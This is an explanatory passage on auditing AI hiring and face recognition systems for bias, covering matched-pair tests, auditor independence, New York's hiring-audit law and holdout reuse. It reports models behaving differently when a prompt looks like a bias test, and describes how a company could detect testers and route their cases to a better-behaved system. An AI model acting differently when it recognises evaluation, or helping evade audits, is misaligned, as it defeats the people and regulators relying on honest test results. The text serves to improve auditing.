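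The way a test signals group membership can even reverse its finding. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked three models for advice on health, salaries and legal problems in 14.8 million prompts. They signaled the user's race with a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Three lists of names had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the correlation between the effects of dialect and those of the other signs was only about 0.49. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signs led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones. A matched-pair test therefore measures the response to a particular sign, so testers should use the signs that appear in real cases, which for résumés include colleges and clubs as well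 as names.

### Answers that change by themselves

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the randomness to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computers, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different decisions in identical runs.

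Some audits report only a *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the decision changes with the group. This can make noise look like bias and can also hide real bias. If a model recommends an applicant 50% of the time with a White name and 40% of the time with a Black name, two runs with different names disagree 50% of the time. Two runs with the same White name also disagree 50% of the time, so comparing these flip rates would suggest that the name has no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate between names exceeds the average of the two same-name rates by only the square of the effect, which here is 0.1², or 1 percentage point.

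McNemar's test avoids this problem because it uses the direction of each change. In 1,000 pairs with these probabilities, about 300 would favor the White name and 200 the Black name, a highly significant difference. Noise alone would favor each name equally often on average, though it makes small effects harder to detect. Testers should still repeat some identical cases, since an employer would want to know that a second run can reverse a rejection.

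### Models that recognize a test

A model trained to avoid discrimination might show less of it when a question looks like a bias test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open-weight models to complete sentences about people with certain physical features, such as long hair. When the wording mentioned gender or resembled a test question, the models chose "they" more often and "he" less often.

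In their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models, in a new session, what an earlier request had been for. When the request had shown four applications side by side, identical except for the names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models had also ranked all four applications equally every time. But they also ranked the applications equally every time when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

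The rate was 0% for single applications and 2% for groups of applications of varying quality, but it depends on how the models are asked. When they could choose "a test of fairness" from a list, they chose it for 70% of the varied groups, but also for 74% of similar groups that contained no racial contrast. A model's answer about the purpose of a request is also only indirect evidence of what affected its decision.

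Testers can reduce the risk by submitting each version on its own, among ordinary applications. Real résumés and an employer's own instructions probably help too. Karvonen and Marks found gaps with realistic instructions, as one would expect if models behave better when they recognize a test. But company details could also change a model's decisions for other reasons, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

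### Equal treatment by an incompetent judge

A screener that gives everyone the same score will pass any matched-pair test. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 versions of eight public chatbots and found that one, the fast version of Grok 3, gave every group of names the same average score for two of three jobs. Webster then gave the chatbots applications for the wrong jobs. For a position in human resources, Grok scored a suitable candidate at 92 out of 100, a call-center manager also at 92, and a finance manager at 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three candidates 83, 61 and 24.

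A tester can detect this by including some clearly unsuitable applications and checking that the system scores them lower. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a system that can tell an accountant from a call-center manager may still be poor at choosing between two accountants.

### From invented cases to real applicants

The base cases in these audits may not resemble real applications. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 invented profiles for each kind of decision. Keita and colleagues used résumés from a public collection that seems to come from a commercial résumé-building site. Strong or weak base cases can also hide a bias, because if a screener accepts or rejects nearly every application whatever the name, few pairs can get different decisions. Borderline applicants might still show a clear gap.

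Some researchers search for cases that reveal bias. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model play people of different races, sexes and political views in everyday situations. If a situation produced no significant difference, the researchers could generate a new version up to three times. They found 506 cases in which the model behaved differently depending on the group it played, and they note that this procedure can't show how common such differences are.

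These audits rarely test the systems employers use. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The audits described here tested models or public chatbots using instructions the researchers wrote, not Workday's software or any employer's hiring system. To test an employer's system without the company's cooperation, testers would have to apply for real jobs under invented names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, which takes up recruiters' time.

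### Differences that matched pairs remove

A matched-pair test doesn't measure error rates on real people, such as the share of qualified applicants from each group that a screener rejects. Measuring those rates requires real applicants and a reliable way to tell which of them are qualified.

The test also misses any harm that comes from real differences between groups. Suppose a screener rejects everyone with a career break of more than six months, and 30% of female applicants but only 10% of male applicants have had one. Changing the name on an application never changes the result, so the matched-pair test finds no gap. Yet the screener rejects women at three times the rate of men. If people who took a break do the job just as well, the rule harms women for no good reason. An audit that compares selection rates, as New York City's hiring law requires, would reveal the difference but not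 its cause.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found a similar problem in American census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for being hired. He changed each person's sex, race and age group to those of the favored group and identified the decisions that changed. Correcting those decisions brought the groups' selection rates closer together. The rates still fell short of the American guideline that each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, because education, working hours and type of employer also differed between the groups.

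## What makes a test independent?

An outside firm can run a bias test and still depend on the company whose system it tests. The company may pay the firm, pick it over a stricter competitor, supply the test cases, decide what counts as a pass, or have the right to keep the results secret. It may also know when the test will happen and prepare for it. Testers are often independent in some of these ways and not in others:

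| | Uninvited test | Cooperative audit | Government laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The tester or an outside funder | Usually the company | Usually a public body |
| Who chooses the tester? | The tester | The company | A public body |
| Who supplies the test cases? | The tester | Often the company | Usually the laboratory |
| Who sets the threshold? | The operator | The company | The laboratory or the agency using the system |
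| Who sets the pass mark? | The tester | Both sides, in advance | The laboratory or the agency |
| Who may publish? | The tester | Depends on the contract | Often the agency |
| Does the company know? | Not necessarily | Yes | Usually |

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was an uninvited test, since the employers didn't know that the résumés were invented. No employer could influence the design, but the researchers, like any applicant, could see only whether someone called back. In a cooperative audit, the company invites the tester in and may let them read the source code, but the tester has to accept the company's conditions.

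Government laboratories vary in how independent their tests are. The US standards agency NIST runs developers' face-matching software on photographs that the developers never see, but the developers choose which version to send. A public body can also have its own interest in the result. Essex Police chose their camera software, set its threshold and decided when to publish the Cambridge findings. GSA ran its own study of selfie checks and appears never to have released the final report.

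### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that independence changes what auditors report comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

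The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the others:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more and the least accurate earned less.

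Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

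The plants also became cleaner, though this effect is much less well established than the effect on honesty. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely significant, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

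Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the incentive helped. But every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

### From factories to software

An AI auditor whom the client chooses and pays has the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's auditors did. Random rechecks should also work well for software, because rerunning a test case takes little effort. If an auditor invents ten results and an inspector repeats a random 20% of all results, the inspector has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the invented ones. Rechecks are possible only if the auditor keeps the test cases and the company keeps the version tested.

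The effect on the companies may carry over less well to AI testing. Gujarat limited emissions by law, and its regulator enforced the limits. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so a plant with an honest auditor had a strong reason to clean up. An AI company that faces no legal limit on its error gaps might not change anything in response to an accurate report.

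AI auditors also have more ways to make a client look good without lying. Gujarat's auditors had to falsify a number the regulator had told them to measure, but a bias auditor can report every number correctly and still choose easy cases, a lenient definition of bias or a sample too small to reveal a gap. Randomly assigning auditors to clients would remove much of the motive to do this, but someone other than the client should also decide how to run the test. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

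### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves most of these decisions to the employer. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary on their websites. The rules from NYC DCWP (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, require an auditor "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

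The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores applicants, the share that scores above the median. The auditor does this by sex, by ethnicity and for combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the American guideline known as the *four-fifths rule*. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.3.

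Few employers have posted audits or the required notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey turned up audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said it did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check these decisions, and the study calls the resulting uncertainty "null compliance".

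Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level.

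*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's nine low ratios in 386, because that study counted ratios rather than audits. Its reports contained about 30 ratios each. If nine in 386 is the usual rate and low ratios occur at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one.

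The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also processed 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women and it rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

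Some audits had more basic problems. In one, the applicants were invented and their scores came from a random-number generator, so the results provided no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

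The city did little to catch such problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarizes the findings. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Auditors also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

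The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Another law firm expects more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine (WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes its work in general). Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to post audits, but it wouldn't add a pass mark or change what auditors must calculate.

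### What an employer's records can't show

Even a complete and honest audit of an employer's records doesn't measure the same thing as a test on an independent sample. The employer's records, like a bank's loan records, usually don't show which rejected applicants were qualified. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) describes a hypothetical company with such a bad reputation among women that only strong female candidates apply. The company then makes sure to accept men and women at equal rates.

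Suppose 100 men apply, of whom 50 are qualified, and 50 women apply, of whom 40 are qualified. The tool selects 50 men and 25 women, all of them qualified. The selection rate is 50% for both sexes, so the impact ratio is 1. Yet the tool has rejected 15 of the 40 qualified women, a false negative rate of 38%, and none of the qualified men. A tester who submitted equally qualified men and women would find this gap.

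Records also leave out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, some of whom work for the auditing firm Eticas, point out that an employer that hires 50 of 100 men and one of two women also gets a perfect ratio. In New York, that employer's audit could omit the women's ratio, because auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the two women are 1.96% of the 102 applicants.

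The cases in an independent sample may not resemble the employer's real applicants, so records of those applicants are still useful for choosing realistic cases. Testers can also use them to check whether the tool's overall selection rates differ between groups.

### The audit of pymetrics

The company pymetrics sold a screening service in which job applicants play 12 short games. It trained a model to find applicants who played like the client's best employees. In 2020 it invited researchers from Northeastern University to check its claim that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how they tried to stay independent:

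- pymetrics paid the university through a grant, and paid in full before it saw the findings.
- It knew about the audit but not which tests the researchers planned.
- The researchers could publish negative results, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.
- They published the contract and the budget.

The researchers read the source code and tried to get a biased model approved by feeding the system manipulated data, but they failed every time. The software allowed an employee to upload a model without checking it for bias, but company procedure required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee. The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed.

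The company met the four-fifths rule partly by retraining models that failed it. It tested each candidate model on a group of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, and didn't deploy a model if none passed. This is a sensible way to reject clearly unequal models, but repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. If ten models slightly below the threshold each have an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. pymetrics said it also checked deployed models on real applicants, which could catch a model that passed by luck, but the audit did not cover those checks.

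The agreed limits of the audit mattered more than this weakness. The researchers promised not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness and not to test combinations of sex and ethnicity. Suppose a model passes 60% of Black men and White women but only 40% of Black women and White men, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women then have the same pass rate, and so do Black and White applicants, but the ratio between Black women and Black men is 0.67. New York's law would require an auditor to report that ratio, but under the pymetrics agreement nobody would have calculated it. The stated reason for excluding combinations was that American regulators didn't recognize them, so choosing a less accurate model to help those groups could lead to a legal dispute.

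The researchers also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise. This means that even a model that picked applicants at random could have passed.

Pymetrics supplied the code, the data and the computer the researchers used, and the researchers assumed that the company was acting in good faith. To check that the code was genuine, they watched an employee train and deploy a model. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed the section on model training from the auditors' own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, at the company's request, because the contract protected trade secrets.

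People disagree about whether companies should fund such audits. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that payment raises legitimate doubts about objectivity, but argue that unpaid audits would exclude testers who can't afford to work for free and would exploit graduate students. Gerchick and colleagues cite critics who worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its product look fair, and about auditors who come to serve the industry they examine.

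Paying auditors in advance answers only part of this criticism. It prevents a company from withholding money after a bad result, but the company can still choose a sympathetic auditor, and the auditor may hope for more work. The Gujarat system dealt with both problems by assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund. An industry levy could finance the same arrangement for AI audits.

### Behaving better during a test

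A company that knows when a test is happening can make its system behave better than usual. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits, so they could turn on their pollution controls for the day. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

An AI company could do something similar. If its system runs on its own servers, it receives every test case and might recognize the tester from an account name, a network address or a burst of nearly identical résumés. It could then send those cases to a more careful model or have an employee check the answers. It could also send a laboratory a version tuned for the test, or fix a problem before a scheduled audit and undo the fix afterwards. Even without intending to deceive anyone, engineers who read about a failed test may fix the published examples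 and leave similar cases broken.

The most direct safeguard is to test without warning, through ordinary accounts, at random times and mixed with ordinary cases. A tester can also check an official audit by comparing its results with those from ordinary accounts. Suppose the tester submits the same 500 applications from minority candidates through both routes. The decisions differ for 40 applications, and the official route gives the better result for 30 of them and the worse result for ten. McNemar's test gives (20 − 1)² / 40 ≈ 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the company should have to explain the difference.

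A secret test set prevents a company from preparing for particular cases. But if the system runs on the company's servers, the set stops being secret once the tester submits it. Testers therefore need fresh cases for each round, or a copy of the software to run on their own computers. However, that copy may not be the version customers use.

To check whether a copy of the system matches the deployed one, the tester can ask the operator for a random sample of recent live decisions and run the same inputs through the copy. If the results differ more often than two runs of the same system would, the copy or its settings don't match. The operator could still remove embarrassing cases from its records. To detect this, the tester can submit some applications through ordinary accounts beforehand and check that they appear in the records.

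### Access for outside testers

Uninvited tests often break a company's rules, because many websites forbid the invented accounts and automated queries that testers need for large matched-pair tests. American researchers used to fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Wilson and Mislove, two of the pymetrics auditors, challenged the law in court because they wanted to test job websites with invented profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). These rulings make prosecution less likely, but a company can still close a tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

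The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks such as discrimination. This helps them study online advertising there, but the law doesn't give them access to an employer's résumé screener or a police camera.

New York's hiring law gives outsiders audit summaries but no access to test the hiring tools themselves. It regulates employers, while most of the tools belong to software vendors. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's underlying software and training data. Even the summaries are hard to find because the city keeps no public collection of them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of any change.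 The researchers recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive.

Technical barriers remain even when the law permits a test. A tester can't reproduce an employer's résumé screener just by buying access to a language model. An outsider who applies for a job sees at most an invitation or a rejection, often weeks later and after a recruiter has also influenced the decision. Face recognition cameras are even harder to test, because a tester can't put volunteers on a police watchlist without police help. Regulators could solve much of the problem for hiring tools by requiring vendors to give approved testers working employer accounts that look like any other customer's.

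## Why keep test data apart from training data?

A tester with full access to a system can still get a misleading result if the developer has already used the test cases to improve it. Training makes a system do well on the data it is trained on, so its score on those cases no longer estimates how well it does on people it has not seen. In the extreme case, a face recognition system could store the right answer for each of 200 test photographs and score 100%, yet be no better at recognizing anyone else. Careful testers therefore use a *holdout*, test data that they keep from the developer so that the system can't be fitted to it.

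### Picking the best score

A developer can also spoil a test without training on it, simply by choosing the version with the best score. Suppose a developer builds 100 variants of a system, each with a true error rate of 10% in some group, and scores them all on the same 200 people from that group. The standard error of each score is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent scores typically lies about 2.5 standard errors below the average, so the best variant will appear to have an error rate of about

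10% − 2.5 × 2.1% ≈ 5%

An exact calculation gives a similar result. A single variant has a 0.8% chance of making ten or fewer errors on 200 people, so the chance that at least one of 100 variants does so is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

The winning variant's true error rate is still 10%, so on 200 new people it will make about 20 errors, usually between 12 and 28. If the system errs for 5% of everyone else, the error gap would seem to have vanished in the first test when it was still 5 points.

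Choosing the variant with the best test score is most misleading for small groups. With 10,000 test subjects, the best variant would appear to err about 9.2% of the time. With 50 subjects, there is a 40% chance that at least one variant makes no errors.

Real variants of one system tend to fail on the same people, so the effect is smaller. If the correlation between two variants' results for the same person were 0.75, the best of 100 would show an error rate of roughly 7.5% on the 200 people. Pymetrics' practice of retraining models until one passed is this kind of selection.

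### Learning from the scores

If the developer fixes the list of variants in advance, a correction for multiple comparisons can deal with the problem. This is much harder when the developer uses each score to decide what to try next.

Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no cases, and the developer sees only the overall score for each submission. The developer submits 100 sets of random guesses, and the best scores about 59%. The developer then reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer for each case. These majority answers will be right in about 71% of the cases, even though the developer has never seen the cases. On new cases, random guesses combined the same way would be right about half the time. Few developers would do this on purpose, but engineers who keep every change that improves the score do something similar.

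*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies how to limit the damage from reusing test data. One remedy is to answer fewer questions and give less detailed answers. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, while a pass or fail result has two. The paper's SparseValidate procedure answers only yes or no, and stops after a set number of questions or failures. With limits of 100 questions and two failures, there are only about 5,000 possible sequences of answers that the developer could have seen before the last question. If a question fixed in advance has a one in a million chance of getting a misleading answer, a question chosen in light of the earlier answers has at most 5,000 times that chance, or 1 in 200.

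Their *reusable holdout*, called Thresholdout, gives numerical answers:

1. The tester chooses a tolerance, such as 1 percentage point, and adds some random noise to it. The tester also sets a budget, which is the number of times the developer may be caught overfitting.
2. The developer asks for an average, such as a new version's error rate in one group.
3. The tester calculates the average on both the training data and the holdout, and compares the difference with the tolerance plus some further noise.
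4. If the difference is smaller, the developer gets the training figure and learns only that the two were close.
5. If it is larger, the developer gets the holdout figure with noise added. The budget falls by one, and the tester replaces the noise from step 1.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the tester stops answering.

A version with error rates of 4.0% on the training data and 4.6% on the holdout would therefore usually get the answer 4.0%, while one with rates of 2% and 9% would get an answer near 9% and use up part of the budget. The noise limits how much any one person in the holdout can affect the answers, a property called *differential privacy*. This makes it hard to fit a system to the particular people in the holdout.

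In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, provided the developer rarely overfits. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls that condition a limitation and proposes exploring one dataset and confirming the findings on another.

The guarantee is of little use to a tester with a few hundred people per group. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof, answering 100 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, requires a holdout of about 55 million people. A conservative standard formula gives about 1,660 people per question, so even 100 separate samples would require only 166,000. By this comparison, the reusable holdout needs fewer people than separate samples only after roughly 30,000 questions. It may well work with far fewer people, but then a tester couldn't rely on the guarantee.

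The method also assumes that the training figure is usually close to the truth. If the developer trained on studio portraits and the holdout consists of phone pictures, the two figures will often differ even without overfitting, and the budget will soon run out. The tester can avoid this by replacing the training data in step 3 with a second sample recruited the same way as the holdout. For most outside testers, though, reporting few results and collecting new samples is simpler.

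### How much harm has reuse done?

Years of reuse did less damage to two famous image benchmarks than these calculations might suggest. Researchers had been tuning models on the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took new pictures from the same sources and followed the original labeling instructions to collect 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

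| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the original test | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Older network (cudaconvnet) | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Best on the original test | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Older network (AlexNet) | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, and the margin of error was only about 1 point, so chance can't explain the drop. The models may have been fitted to the old test images, or the new images may have been harder. Later models lost less than earlier ones, although they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images and should have lost the most if fitting were the main cause. The ranking of the models also barely changed. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original ImageNet test.

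The result partly depends on the measure. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older network's only doubled. But a uniform increase in difficulty would produce that pattern too, so it isn't good evidence of overfitting. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found that tuning on the test set did not lead to overfitting.

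This is only partly reassuring for bias tests, because the studies measured overall accuracy on benchmarks with thousands of images. A score for 60 Black women is much easier to inflate by selection. The harder pictures also suggest that tests from different years may not be comparable. Small differences in how the team chose images changed accuracy by more than 10 points, which is larger than many of the gaps that bias tests look for.

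Language models create a more direct problem, called *contamination*. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include published test questions and their answers. If a model has memorized 30% of the questions and would get 70% of the others right, it scores 79%. Bias tests can also end up in the training data. The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment have been in print since 2004, so a model might learn to treat Emily and Lakisha equally but still discriminate between people whose names weren't in the experiment.

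A tester can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. The new questions may be harder, so the tester can also include a model whose training ended before the old questions appeared. Suppose this model falls from 70% on the old questions to 66% on the new ones, while a recent model falls from 90% to 79%. Harder questions probably explain about 4 points of the recent model's 11-point drop, and memorization may explain the other 7.

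### One police dataset, four suppliers

The National Physical Laboratory has tested face recognition software from NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight on its 2022 Equitability Study Dataset, so the results can be compared. On the still photographs, NEC's and Idemia's software ranked the right person first in every search, and Cognitec's did so in 3,510 of 3,513.

The thresholds are not comparable because each product has its own scale. NEC's default is 0.6, Essex Police set Corsight's software at 55, and the laboratory gives 3,500 as a suitable value for Idemia's. To compare the products fairly, a tester sets each one to the same false positive rate and then compares the missed matches.

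Reuse becomes a problem when someone chooses settings on the same images they use to measure the results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports perfect results for every group at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, a range the laboratory found by looking at the scores in the same test. The wide range is reassuring, but by the 3/*n* rule, a perfect result on 401 people could still occur with false matches for about one person in 130. Worse photographs would also lower the scores of correct matches, which could reveal a gap between groups. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the software missed 2.6% of matches for Asian subjects and 7.5% for Black subjects.

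The Home Office's *Summary* of the Idemia test states that the recommended settings will draw on these results and other sources. This is sensible, but the same images then can't be used to check the settings independently. The Home Office had chosen Idemia partly based on tests in its own environment. If those tests used different photographs, the laboratory's test checked Idemia on new images, which is better than choosing and checking on the same ones.

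Even small corrections made after seeing the first results can favor a product. In the Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory marked the eye positions by hand in 28 photographs whose first results looked anomalous. Operators can also do this in real use, but correcting only the suspicious cases tends to raise the score, here by at most 0.8 points.

The laboratory doesn't appear to have stated whether any supplier had access to the images. Mansfield reports that NEC wrote a program to the laboratory's specification to run thousands of searches automatically, and that the police provided the server and the software license. Idemia supplied a script for the same purpose, and Cognitec's product already had the function. None of these arrangements requires a supplier to see the images. The laboratory also doesn't appear to have stated who ran Corsight's software. It planned to give the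 dataset to the Metropolitan Police for future tests. Participants agreed to further evaluations of face recognition for policing, which would not obviously cover training.

A supplier could also fit its software to the dataset without seeing it, by submitting successive versions and studying the error rates for each group. The published reports show only one round per supplier, too few for much fitting. The risk will grow with each retest, including any test of the software Corsight updated after the Cambridge study.

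The laboratory could keep the old dataset for comparisons and add a small fresh sample to each new test. If one product did much better than its rivals on the old images but not on the new ones, fitting to the old images would be a likely explanation.

### Three separate samples

A tester who wants to find failures, help repair them and check the repair needs three samples of different people:

| Sample | Purpose | Who uses it | How often |
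|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find failures in many groups and conditions | The tester | As often as needed |
| Repair | Train the system, adjust settings and compare versions | The developer | As often as needed |
| Confirmation | Compare the old version with the repaired one | Only the tester | Once |

The easiest way to make the samples equally difficult is to recruit everyone together and randomly assign people to samples within each group. The tester should assign people, not photographs, because training on one picture of someone may improve the result on another. Searching for duplicates also helps. In the 2022 study, the laboratory searched the police custody photographs for participants and removed four people from the custody set.

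Before the confirmation test, the developer stops changing the repaired version. The tester writes down the groups, the threshold and the result that would count as success, and then runs the old and repaired versions on the confirmation sample.

A useless repair can look successful if the tester runs only the repaired version on a fresh sample. Suppose a tester runs a system on 100 people from each of 20 groups, and the true error rate is 10% for every group. The worst group will show an error rate of about 16% by chance. If the developer then makes an ineffective repair for that group, the repaired system will show an error rate of about 10% on a fresh sample. Running the old version on the same sample would reveal that the repair did nothing, because its error rate would also be about 10%.

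Testing both versions on the same people also reduces the number of people needed. Suppose a repair lowers a group's error rate from 20% to 10% by correcting the result for 12% of people and making it wrong for another 2%. Detecting this improvement with 80% power takes about 110 people, compared with about 200 per version if the tester uses different people for each. Showing that the remaining gap between groups is acceptably small requires an equivalence test, and usually many more people.

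If the repair fails, the next attempt needs a new confirmation sample. If the participants agreed to it, the developer can use the old sample to make the next repair, so each round after the first requires only one new sample.

### When there are too few people

Collecting three samples of a small group can be very expensive. If the group makes up 3% of users and nobody has recorded who belongs to it, finding 400 members for each sample means contacting about 40,000 people. Dividing an existing dataset instead can leave very few people in each sample. The police dataset includes only 45 Asian men, or 15 per sample. If the software failed for 10% of them, a sample of 15 would have a 21% chance of containing no failures.

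When few members of a group can be recruited, dividing them unequally among discovery, repair and confirmation can make the confirmation test more precise. Suppose a tester can recruit only 300 people. A discovery sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one person affected by a failure that hits 5% of the group. If another 60 are used for repair, 180 remain for confirmation. The margin of error around a 10% error rate is about 4.4 percentage points with 180 people, compared with 5.9 points if each sample had 100. The developer could also recruit other people for the repair at its own expense, which would leave all 300 for the tester.

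Another option is *cross-validation*. The tester divides the people into three groups, the developer repairs the system using two of them, and the tester checks it on the third. They repeat this until each group has been used once for testing. Everyone contributes to both repair and testing, but the developer has to make the repair three times from the same starting point, without seeing the results in between. The results estimate how well the repair method works, not the exact error rate of the final version. If the developer changes the method after seeing the results, the tester needs new people to check it. If no one is left to recruit, the tester should report the repair as unconfirmed.

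## How can test findings improve the system?

A bias test can show that a system often fails a certain group, but the developer needs to know why before fixing it. Suppose a face recognition system often rejects older women. The developer may have trained it on too few photographs of older women, or chosen a model too simple to capture how faces age. Or the women's phones may take pictures too blurred for any software to match. Collecting more photographs would help in the first case but do little in the other two.

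### Finding the cause

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into three parts:

error rate = variance + poor fit + noise

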